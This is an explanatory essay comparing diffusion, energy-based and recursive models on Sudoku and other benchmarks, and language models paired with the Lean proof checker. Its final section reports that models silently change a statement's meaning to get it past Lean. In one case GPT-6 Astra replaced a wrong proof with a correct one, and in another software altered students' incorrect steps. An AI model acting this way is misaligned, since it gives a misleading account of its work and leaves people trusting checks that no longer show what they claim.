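*Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, November 2026) adds two outputs to the model's vocabulary: one deletes the current token, and the other inserts a blank before it. A single insertion before "San" then repairs the sentence. To create training examples, software aligns a flawed draft with the correct text by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order. It marks surplus tokens for deletion and gaps for insertion. Training also runs over several stages, each carrying some of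 the model's own predictions into the next.

In one experiment, LLaDA2.1-mini's base model was trained on the same data with and without insertion and deletion. Adding these operations raised the average over twelve benchmarks from 54.9 to 57.1, while the model filled slightly more tokens per pass. Seven scores went up and five went down. One set of programming problems improved from 13.9% to 24.3%, but the score on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, fell from 30% to 24%. The difference was much larger when the model filled all the blanks in a block at once and relied on later edits to correct mistakes. The average was then 27.5 with replacement only and 47.2 with insertion and deletion, which was still below the 57.1 reached with more cautious filling.

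Both versions were trained on blocks of 32 tokens, and both still struggle with longer ones. With blocks of 128, the new version's average fell to 51.3 and the old one's to 37.0. With blocks of 256, they fell to 13.2 and 6.5. Training on longer blocks might help, but these models cannot yet work reliably on several hundred unfilled positions at once, which the claim about seeing the whole text would require.

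### Larger diffusion models

Most of the unfavourable results concern models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and diffusion models have since grown. *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Inception's Mercury 3, released on October 19, 2026, is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. Mercury 3 matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks. It writes over 1,000 tokens per second, four to eight times as fast as those two models. These results would be hard to explain if writing text out of order were a general weakness.

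Agent performance has improved as well. The co-founder of TinyFish AI, an early customer, reported that Mercury 3 completed 50% of the 50 navigation tasks the company ran on live websites, significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol. That is much higher than the 2% to 7.5% that the small diffusion models managed in Lu and colleagues' study, although the tasks differ. The improvement does not require a very large model. The 16-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained scored about 65% on BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark on which the best small diffusion model had scored 28%. The two studies used different selections of problems, so these scores are only roughly comparable. inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, a page for a later model in the series with insertion and deletion built in, describes that model as designed for agents.

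The customer's figure still means that half of the tasks failed, and it does not show whether the failures were repeated actions, malformed calls or something else. The text of Inception's announcement gives no hallucination rate for Mercury 3. The day after the launch, Constantin (2026) reported in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had yet published a test of the model.

The largest diffusion model in Guo and Tan's study, LLaDA2.0-mini, has 16 billion parameters and was developed from the conventional model Ling-mini-2.0. Both have had assistant training. On the short Wikipedia questions, LLaDA2.0-mini was wrong in 89.9% of its answers and Ling-mini-2.0 in 90.6%, so the diffusion model no longer did worse. Three smaller diffusion models with assistant training still did worse than their conventional counterparts, by 4 to 14 points. LLaDA2.0-mini also treated only 39% of invented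 names as real, against 80% for Ling-mini-2.0. But 71% of its refusals used one of two stock phrases, such as "As of now, there is no...", which suggests that it learned to decline questions of this form from its assistant training, and a conventional model could learn to do the same.

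## Networks that revise a whole answer: energy-based and recursive models on Sudoku

Wang and colleagues' diffusion models did badly when they had to draft a long block of text at once and repair it afterwards. Energy-based and recursive models similarly keep a complete draft of the answer and can change any part of it at every step, though they mostly work on smaller problems. Most of the evidence comes from Sudoku, where the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A digit in one corner can depend on digits far away, so a solver that fills the cells in a fixed order will often guess wrong and need to go back. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, which makes answers easy to mark.

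### Searching for a low energy

An energy-based model takes a problem x and a candidate answer y and returns a single number, the energy E(x, y). Developers train it to give good answers low energies. To solve a problem, the software starts from a rough or random y and repeats the step

y ← y − α∇E(x, y),

where ∇E is the gradient, the direction in which small changes to y raise the energy fastest, and α is the step size. The network's parameters stay fixed during the search, and only the answer changes.

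Gradients require quantities that can change gradually, so each Sudoku cell holds a probability for every digit. In a 4×4 example with digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes, only the first two cells of the top row are blank. A simple energy is the expected number of clashes when each digit is sampled from its cell's probabilities. Two equal digits count as one clash for each row, column or box they share.

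| Correct grid, E = 0 | Duplicated 2, E = 3 | Two digits swapped, E = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | **2** 2 3 4 | **2 1** 3 4 |
| 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 |
| 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

In the middle grid, the wrong 2 clashes with the 2 next to it in both the row and the box, and with another 2 in the column. If t is the probability of the wrong 2 in that cell and 1 − t the probability of the correct 1, these three clashes give an energy of 3t, with a slope of 3. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers t by 0.3, so t goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, while the energy falls from 3 to 2.1, 1.2 and 0.3. A fourth step takes both t and the energy to zero, and the grid is correct.

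The same search fails on the right-hand grid. Correcting only one cell would repeat a digit in the row and the box, which raises the energy from 2 to 3. If p and q are the probabilities of the wrong digits in the two cells, the energy is 3p + 3q − 4pq. At p = q = 1, lowering either probability a little raises the energy, so the search stops there. Even if both cells change together, the energy must rise to 2.25 before it can fall to 0. A search that starts with both wrong digits at 70% probability finds the solution, but one that starts with both at 80% ends on the wrong grid.

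The energy here counts broken rules, so an energy above zero means the answer is wrong. A real energy-based model learns its energy from data, so a wrong answer may have the lowest energy.

### Kona's Sudoku demonstration

The best-known commercial claim for this design comes from Logical Intelligence, which LeCun joined in January 2026. The company's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes its model Kona as drafting a whole chain of reasoning at once, in continuous vectors instead of tokens. Kona can also score partial drafts, which is meant to show where a plan has gone wrong. The company argues that energy-based models should do the reasoning, while language models coordinate the work and translate to and from ordinary language.

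Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (February 2026) reports results from about a week of a public demonstration. Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. Five language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) solved 2% overall, working for up to 90 seconds. GPT-5.2 did best among them, at 6.9%. Kona solved nearly 13,000 puzzles for about $4 in computing, while the language models' attempts cost around $11,000.

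Logical Intelligence attributes the gap to "an inherent structural limitation" of models that commit to one token at a time. It says neither more computation nor more Sudoku puzzles would remove this limitation. Kona was much better at the task under the demonstration's conditions, but those conditions leave other explanations for the gap open.

One difference between Kona and the language models is their training. Kona learned the constraints of Sudoku, although the company says it did not train on solved puzzles. In a separate experiment, it learned from solutions with half the digits hidden. The language models had no special training on Sudoku, and the company argues that fine-tuning them would have tested only their memory of solutions. Because the training differed, the comparison cannot show how much of Kona's lead comes from its architecture.

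*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) shows that conventional next-token transformers can learn to solve Sudokus. In the failures it illustrates, the model's first mistake was to fill in a difficult cell when an easy one was available. This kind of error comes from having to commit to one cell after another, and a network that revises the whole grid does not have to choose an order.

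The company also switched off code execution so that the language models could not write and run a brute-force search program. That was reasonable for a test of reasoning, but such a program never returns a wrong grid, so Kona's 96.2% is poor by comparison.

### How language models have done since

Language models were bad at Sudoku long before Kona. Seely (2025) found that the best of them solved fewer than 15% of a set of Sudoku variants unaided. As late as April 2026, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each failed all 200 puzzles they tried from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

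By October the results had changed. In a new test on 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44% by reasoning in writing, with no examples to learn from.

| Outcome on 50 puzzles | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 27 | 22 |
| No answer (output limit or provider error) | 14 | 11 |
| Digit repeated in a row, column or box | 3 | 12 |
| Other failures | 6 | 5 |

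GPT-6 Astra left 6 of the 50 puzzles unanswered and broke a rule on 4 others, so it solved at most 80%. With so few puzzles, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's solve rate is about 40% to 67%. But these models still write one token after another, so the rise from zero in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that this method has a limit more computation cannot remove.

Much of the gain probably comes from longer written reasoning, which lets a model try a digit, find a contradiction and go back. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test on several kinds of logic puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 1 of 300 puzzles without extended reasoning and 82 with it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of about 51,000 tokens per Sudoku. At that length, it would have needed to write more than 560 tokens per second to finish within 90 seconds, so a time limit like the one in Kona's demonstration would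 have cut off many of its attempts.

Language models are still weak at these puzzles in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 failed nearly half of the Sudokus, at a cost of about a dollar each. On Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, it solved 26% of the mazes and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%. Small specialised networks do much better on both tasks for far less money.

A language model that can run code only has to write the search program, a common programming exercise, and copy the puzzle into it correctly. A constraint solver can also give a model feedback. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), this feedback substantially improved GPT-5.5's results on puzzles it read from images, while two weaker open models gained less.

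### Why Kona's wrong grids matter less than wrong facts

Kona failed on 3.8% of puzzles, or roughly 500 in that week. That failure rate alone would meet only the loosest safety integrity level. But a short program can check every row, column and box and confirm that the original digits are unchanged. If a puzzle has only one solution, any grid that passes is that solution, so the program catches every error without an answer key.

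The system can then try again from a different starting point. If attempts fail independently, 0.14% of puzzles remain unsolved after two attempts and about 0.005% after three. The model may fail on some puzzles from every starting point, but the system could pass those to an ordinary solver, and the user would never receive a wrong grid.

A wrong birthday in a paragraph cannot be caught this way, because nothing in the question or the answer shows that it is false. The difference comes from the task, not Kona's architecture, because the same program would catch every wrong grid from GPT-5.2. An energy-based model may need fewer attempts at a Sudoku, but its errors are no easier to detect.

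### Repeated passes through a small network

Recursive models also revise a whole answer, but most of them don't compute an energy. A network simply transforms its own draft many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025, has 27 million parameters in two small transformers. Both read the problem x. One updates a fast-changing state z_L, and the other a slower state z_H, which holds the current answer:

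z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), repeated twice,

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H), once.

Only the fast transformer reads x directly, and the slow one receives it through z_L. The software runs this pair of updates twice per segment and runs 16 segments at test time. During training, it compares the network's answer with the correct solution after each segment, so the network learns to improve on whatever draft it receives.

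*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network. The network updates a scratch state six times using the problem and the current answer, then updates the answer once. Three such rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps, for a total of up to 336 passes through the network.

Both models train on only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, each shuffled 1,000 times in ways that respect the rules, and are then tested on 423,000 others. The table gives the percentage solved. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three examples and gets two attempts.

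| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M or 19M | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The version of TRM that does best on Sudoku cannot solve a single maze, so a developer has to choose the design for each task. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM four layers instead of two, with fewer passes to keep the computation similar, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks memorise the few training puzzles, but the paper offers no theory to support this.

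TRM's ARC-AGI scores attracted attention because they beat those of several much larger language models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer language models have since overtaken TRM. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Doroshenko's list of benchmark scores has GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM is notable for reaching its scores with 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, awarded the paper first place in its 2025 competition.

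### Which parts of the design do the work

Sapient attributed HRM's ability to its two speeds. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the ARC Prize team tested this claim by changing one component at a time. On hidden tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same procedure, came within about 5 points of HRM on the public tasks. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

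The outer loop, which feeds each draft back into the network, mattered much more. A second pass through this loop added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Schiff and colleagues found a similar pattern in diffusion models.

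ARC Prize also found that HRM learns each ARC task during training, from the examples that come with the task. When the team removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM is given an identification number for each task and cannot attempt a task whose number was not in its training data, so it cannot take a new problem from a user the way a language model can.

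*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) comes close to the comparison that Kona's demonstration lacks. It compared HRM with four other networks trained on the same Sudoku puzzles, with broadly similar settings and parameter counts. A plain transformer that makes one pass left more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. A transformer that updates a single state 16 times slightly outperformed HRM. On this evidence, a network needs repeated passes to solve hard Sudoku but does not need HRM's two update speeds. It does not need an energy function either, since none of these networks had one.

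### Where the search gets stuck

The trap in the 4×4 example also occurs in practice. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) followed HRM's internal state on individual puzzles. The error typically fell quickly and then stayed flat for many segments. After that, it either dropped abruptly to zero or never reached it. In some of the failures, the state had settled at a false fixed point, where further passes returned the same wrong grid.

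Ren and Liu scored wrong grids with an energy much like the one above, which counts surplus digits in every row, column and box. In the case they mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum, and the count had to rise slightly before falling to zero at the correct grid. They caution that this does not prove HRM minimises such a count.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as refining its solution step by step, which seems to contradict this. But their evidence is mostly averages over many puzzles. If the model jumps to the solution of each puzzle at a different moment, the average still improves smoothly. Ren and Liu see this smooth improvement when they average their own results.

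HRM also made stranger errors on easy puzzles, which a test on hard puzzles alone would not have revealed. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, and when Ren and Liu gave it grids with just one row or one cell missing, it held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution and then changed it, and sometimes it never filled in the one missing digit correctly. It can even overwrite digits that the puzzle supplies, because nothing in the network prevents this.

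HRM carries its continuous state from one pass to the next, so it lacks the rounding to tokens that Raju and Netrapalli regard as a form of error correction. But its drift disappeared when Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data, and its score on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Running the model several times in slightly different ways produced larger gains. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, and used ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. They then took a majority vote among the runs that reached an answer.

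| Method | Sudoku-Extreme solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both | 85.4% |
| Both, with easier puzzles in training | 96.9% |

Much of HRM's original failure rate therefore came from unlucky starting points rather than from puzzles beyond its ability. A program can check each grid directly, which is a better way to choose among the answers than a vote.

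Later designs try to make the network settle more reliably. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several, including Equilibrium Reasoners, whose training aims to make every stable point a solution, and the Contraction Mapping Model, which forces the state to converge. But a network can converge on a wrong answer. The model in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), which repeatedly updates its predicted probabilities for each cell, still settles on a stable but wrong grid for a few Sudokus. The paper proposes restarting the model whenever the grid breaks a rule.

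### Energy-Based Transformers

A programmer can write down the rules of Sudoku, but mostly not those of language. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to learn an energy for text. Its network takes the text so far and a candidate set of probabilities for the next token, and computes an energy for the pair. The software starts with random values for the candidate and adjusts them over several gradient steps to lower the energy. During training, it compares the final probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network so that the search ends closer to that token.

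The text model refines its prediction for each token before writing it, but like any autoregressive model, it then moves on to the next token rather than revising the whole answer.

Gladstone and colleagues compared an Energy-Based Transformer with a conventional transformer trained in the same way. They tested both on data similar to the training text and on four less familiar datasets. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

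| Data | Conventional transformer | Energy-Based Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD, questions about passages | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BIG-bench elementary mathematics | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BIG-bench Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was slightly worse on familiar text and better on three of the four unfamiliar sets. Running more steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate from several together lowered perplexity on unfamiliar data by as much as 29%, with larger gains on data less like the training text. The pattern was similar for images. The energy-based model removed noise a little better than a diffusion model at the noise level used in training (27.3 against 26.6 decibels of signal quality), and much better at twice that level (23.3 against 19.6).

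This property would help reliability, because many systems fail on unusual inputs. But the models had at most 800 million parameters and were too weak to answer many of the benchmark questions correctly. Lower perplexity on mathematics problems means that a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text, which may not lead to fewer wrong answers. The extra steps also require more computation, and the conventional transformer had no comparable way to use more computation on each token. Written reasoning did not help these small models. Gladstone and colleagues also report that training is sensitive to its settings, and that the models perform poorly when many different answers are acceptable. Open-ended writing often allows many acceptable answers.

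Independent evidence on the learned energy is mixed. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) generated eight candidates with a trained Energy-Based Transformer and kept the one with the lowest total energy, which reduced perplexity by only 0.020%. The model was very small, at 45 million parameters, and the test text was similar to the training data, where Gladstone and colleagues also found the least benefit. Even so, a score that barely separates better candidates from worse ones would do little to catch errors.

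Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with a related design in *OpenEBFM*, training models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. The models use the energy to adjust an internal vector in a single gradient step, then predict the next token from that vector. On 19 sets of questions, the largest of these models averaged 40.3% to 44.7%, depending on the training text, against 36.1% to 39.8% for GPT-style models of the same depth. *NRGPT* (2025) instead builds the energy into the transformer block itself.

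Pu and colleagues matched the amount of training text, but the gradient step adds computation for each token, so a larger conventional model using the same total computation might have closed the gap. The two designs may also have been scored on different sets of questions. On the larger question sets, the GPT-style scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be on samples of 500 questions, while the energy-based scores are not. Sampling alone would not explain an average gap of 4 to 5 points. On other collections of text, the two designs were nearly equal, at 1.35 and 1.37 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The result is encouraging for energy-based language models in general, but it does not replicate the finding about unfamiliar data, because the architecture and tests are different.

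### Beyond puzzles

Only the work on text is directly relevant to the errors of language models, and neither Gladstone and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues measured hallucination. Both designs learn to match their training text, so Kalai and colleagues' argument should apply to them too. Recursive networks have been tested on language only in small trials. On multiple-choice questions, the 201-million-parameter model from *Reasoning on the Simplex* was competitive with the small and medium versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but only after repeated updates. The comparison did not equalize the models' computation or test generated text.

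Logical Intelligence intends Kona for industrial control, chip design and energy grid management, which it describes as constraint problems like Sudoku. The comparison partly holds, because engineers can write down many of the constraints and use software to check a proposed schedule or circuit against them. But if a rule is missing, a schedule can satisfy all the written ones and still overload a line, and an energy score computed from the same incomplete rules would not reveal the error. Where the rules are complete, engineers already have conventional solvers. Kona would have to beat those solvers on speed or problem size, and beating language models at Sudoku gives little indication of whether it can.

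In January 2026, Logical Intelligence announced pilot programmes with partners in energy, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors, to begin that quarter. Six months later, the company's page for a July event, *Building Deterministic AI*, listed three recent posts: the essay on energy-based reasoning, the Sudoku demonstration, and an article about Aleph, its system for coordinating models on formal proofs. None of the posts includes a failure rate from a pilot.

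## Language models joined to a proof checker

A proof checker can test proofs of any mathematical statement that can be written in a formal language, much as a short program can catch every wrong Sudoku grid. Several companies now pair a language model with a checker, usually Lean. The model writes a proof, and the checker accepts it or reports an error. After an error, the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a set limit.

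### A rejected proof and an accepted one

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from a fixed set of rules. Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. A model might first submit this:

```
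theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n :=
  fun n => rfl
```

The text before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The word `rfl` claims that the two sides become identical once Lean expands the definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1. Which rule applies depends on the second number. In 0 + n the second number is the unknown n, so neither rule applies, and Lean rejects the proof with a message that the two sides do not match. The model can use the message to write a second attempt:

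```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0 => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

This proof has two cases. For 0, the first rule turns 0 + 0 into 0. For n + 1, the second rule turns 0 + (n + 1) into (0 + n) + 1. The theorem for the smaller number n gives 0 + n = n, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds 1 to both sides. Lean accepts the proof because stepping down from any number eventually reaches 0.

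The first attempt failed even though the statement is true, so a rejection shows only that one particular proof does not work.

### What acceptance guarantees

When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, as long as the checker never accepts an invalid proof. Lean's acceptance does not show that the formal statement matches the original English, or that an accompanying explanation is correct.

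Lean can accept a proof that is incomplete or that rests on unproven assumptions. A writer can put `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean gives a warning instead of an error. A writer can also add axioms, which Lean takes as true. Mintpath's repository *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, which would settle a famous open question in computer science. The proof contains no `sorry` but adds two axioms, described as classical results. Even if Lean accepts every line, the proof establishes P ≠ NP only if those axioms are true and the formal definitions of P and NP are correct. Another manuscript claims a Lean-verified proof that P = NP.

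A reader who wants to rely on a checked proof therefore has to examine the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but not the proof itself, which is usually far longer.

### From wrong proofs to missing ones

Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 5% of independent tries. A user who accepted the first try unchecked would get a wrong proof 19 times out of 20. With a checker and 60 tries, the user gets a correct proof 95% of the time and no proof the other 5%. The model still errs as often on each try, but the checker keeps every wrong proof of the formal statement from reaching the user.

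*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports two examples of such a failure in research mathematics. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, tried to formalise the results of two papers. After more than 40 hours on one, it returned 751 lines with two steps marked `sorry`, which its report described as the paper's deepest mathematical content. After more than 24 hours on the other, it returned a single theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. LeanMarathon, a system built for long formalisations, proved both sets of results without gaps, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. The `sorry` marks showed exactly what Aristotle had left unproved, whereas an ordinary written proof can hide the same gap behind the word "clearly".

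There is still little evidence from published mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean reducing errors, but even if Lean made no difference, three unrelated retractions would all fall among the papers without Lean code about one time in six.

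### AlphaProof, Aristotle and Aleph

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof drew wide attention to this approach in 2024. It learned by attempting formal problems and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, giving the two a combined score at the silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to find some of the proofs.

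Harmonic's system combines a search for Lean proofs with a language model that reasons informally and suggests intermediate results (Achim, Best and colleagues, *Aristotle*, 2025). It proved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025 (Pavan Kumar, *When AI Learned to Prove*, 2026).

Logical Intelligence's Aleph divides a problem into smaller statements, tries to prove each in Lean, and revises its plan based on which proofs succeed. The company tested it on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition. *Aleph prover* reports a score of 668 as of January 6, 2026, and a later version reports all 672 on August 25. In the August run, Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one problem. The average problem took about six hours and cost $74. Many Putnam solutions are public, so the models may have seen some in training, which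 would make the score weaker evidence of ability but would not invalidate the accepted proofs.

Logical Intelligence produced the 668 proofs by pairing Aleph with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a conventional language model, so they are not evidence for Kona, the energy-based model the company also develops. The company describes Aleph's reasoning models as "currently standard LLMs" and presents integration with Kona as a later step. A press release about an earlier score also described Aleph as "built on top of an LLM"; it is quoted in *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, a Lean forum thread that Jiang (2025) started. The release still treated the score as a sign that energy-based architectures offer a path to trustworthy AI. The score cannot support that conclusion if a language model wrote the proofs. The company's account of the August run does not name the underlying model.

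The strongest results now go well beyond competition problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open for 47 years. The problem concerns two similar functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2×2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing determinants of any size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's theorem, computing the permanent of an n×n table takes at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) additions and multiplications, up to a constant in the exponent. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n.

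Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Even rare mistakes add up at that length, so the proofs are dependable mainly because Lean checks every step. 新智元 also points out that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper.

### True theorems with the wrong meaning

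*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful Lean version requires the set K to be nonempty and concludes that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y in K. A second version omits this requirement. It is false for the empty set, so no proof exists, and the mistake will show up when the model fails to find one.

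A third version swaps the order of the quantifiers: for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, because x can equal y. It holds even for f(x) = x on the entire real line, where f has no maximum. A model can prove it in one line, and Lean will correctly accept the proof, but the theorem doesn't show that f has a maximum. A checker thus tends to miss translation errors that make a claim trivial, though it tends to expose those that make it false.

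Definitions in Lean's library can also differ from ordinary usage. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) discusses a translation of a statement about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member. The library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the condition, which a reader of the original statement would not expect.

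Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI systems mistranslate statements into Lean. They asked the systems to translate, but not prove, 227 statements from four university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed. Two language models graded these for faithfulness and rejected 67. At least two of three human reviewers agreed that 54 of the 67 were mistranslations.

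Another way to find translation errors is to use problems with a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to such a problem, the formal statement does not match the original problem. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), this test flagged 1.8% of the problems GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The test misses any mistranslation with only one provable answer, or none. In a third study, *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared students' proof steps with their Lean translations.

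| Translator and material | Unfaithful translations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent, 198 textbook statements | at least 54 (27%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Aristotle, 53 textbook statements | 6 (11%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, 214 textbook statements | at least 1 (0.5%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 218 textbook statements | at least 3 (1.4%) | Zhang and colleagues |
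| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition problems | 1.8% flagged | *Efficient Proof Generation* |
| LeanSide, 1,038 correct student steps | 18 (2%) | *LeanSide* |
| LeanSide, 117 incorrect student steps | 22 (19%) | *LeanSide* |
| Human translators, 672 Putnam problems | at least 28 (4%) | Logical Intelligence |

The last row comes from Aleph's work on PutnamBench, whose problems researchers had translated by hand. Aleph found 28 formal statements that did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections.

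The newest models seem to make far fewer errors than the GPT-5.2 agent, but their error rates are the least certain in the table. AI reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, examined only the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. In earlier tests against human labels, this review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also public, so their statements may have been in the models' training data.

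Automatic judges become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

A judge might miss 10% of wrong translations and reject 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but if 1% are wrong, only 8% are. When errors are rare, most rejections are false alarms, and people have to sort them from the real errors.

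### How checking can hide an error

Feedback from Lean helps a model produce more faithful translations, but also more unfaithful ones. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. When it could see Lean's error messages and revise, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may change what the statement means. The judges accepted 83% of the results after one or two repair steps, but only 12% after 19 to 24.

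The same process explains why LeanSide altered so many of the students' incorrect steps. Some of these could not compile as written, so the software corrected them, even though it was instructed to keep the student's meaning when it was wrong. These errors are especially harmful in a tool for finding mistakes, because the translation is least faithful on the steps where students made mistakes.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that whole proofs can change in the same way. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Lean had verified the theorem, but anyone who took this to mean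 that the original proof was correct would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. A bound on the pressure also differs, and the Lean proof reaches it by another method. The formal theorem still holds, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma cannot rely on the Lean check for it.

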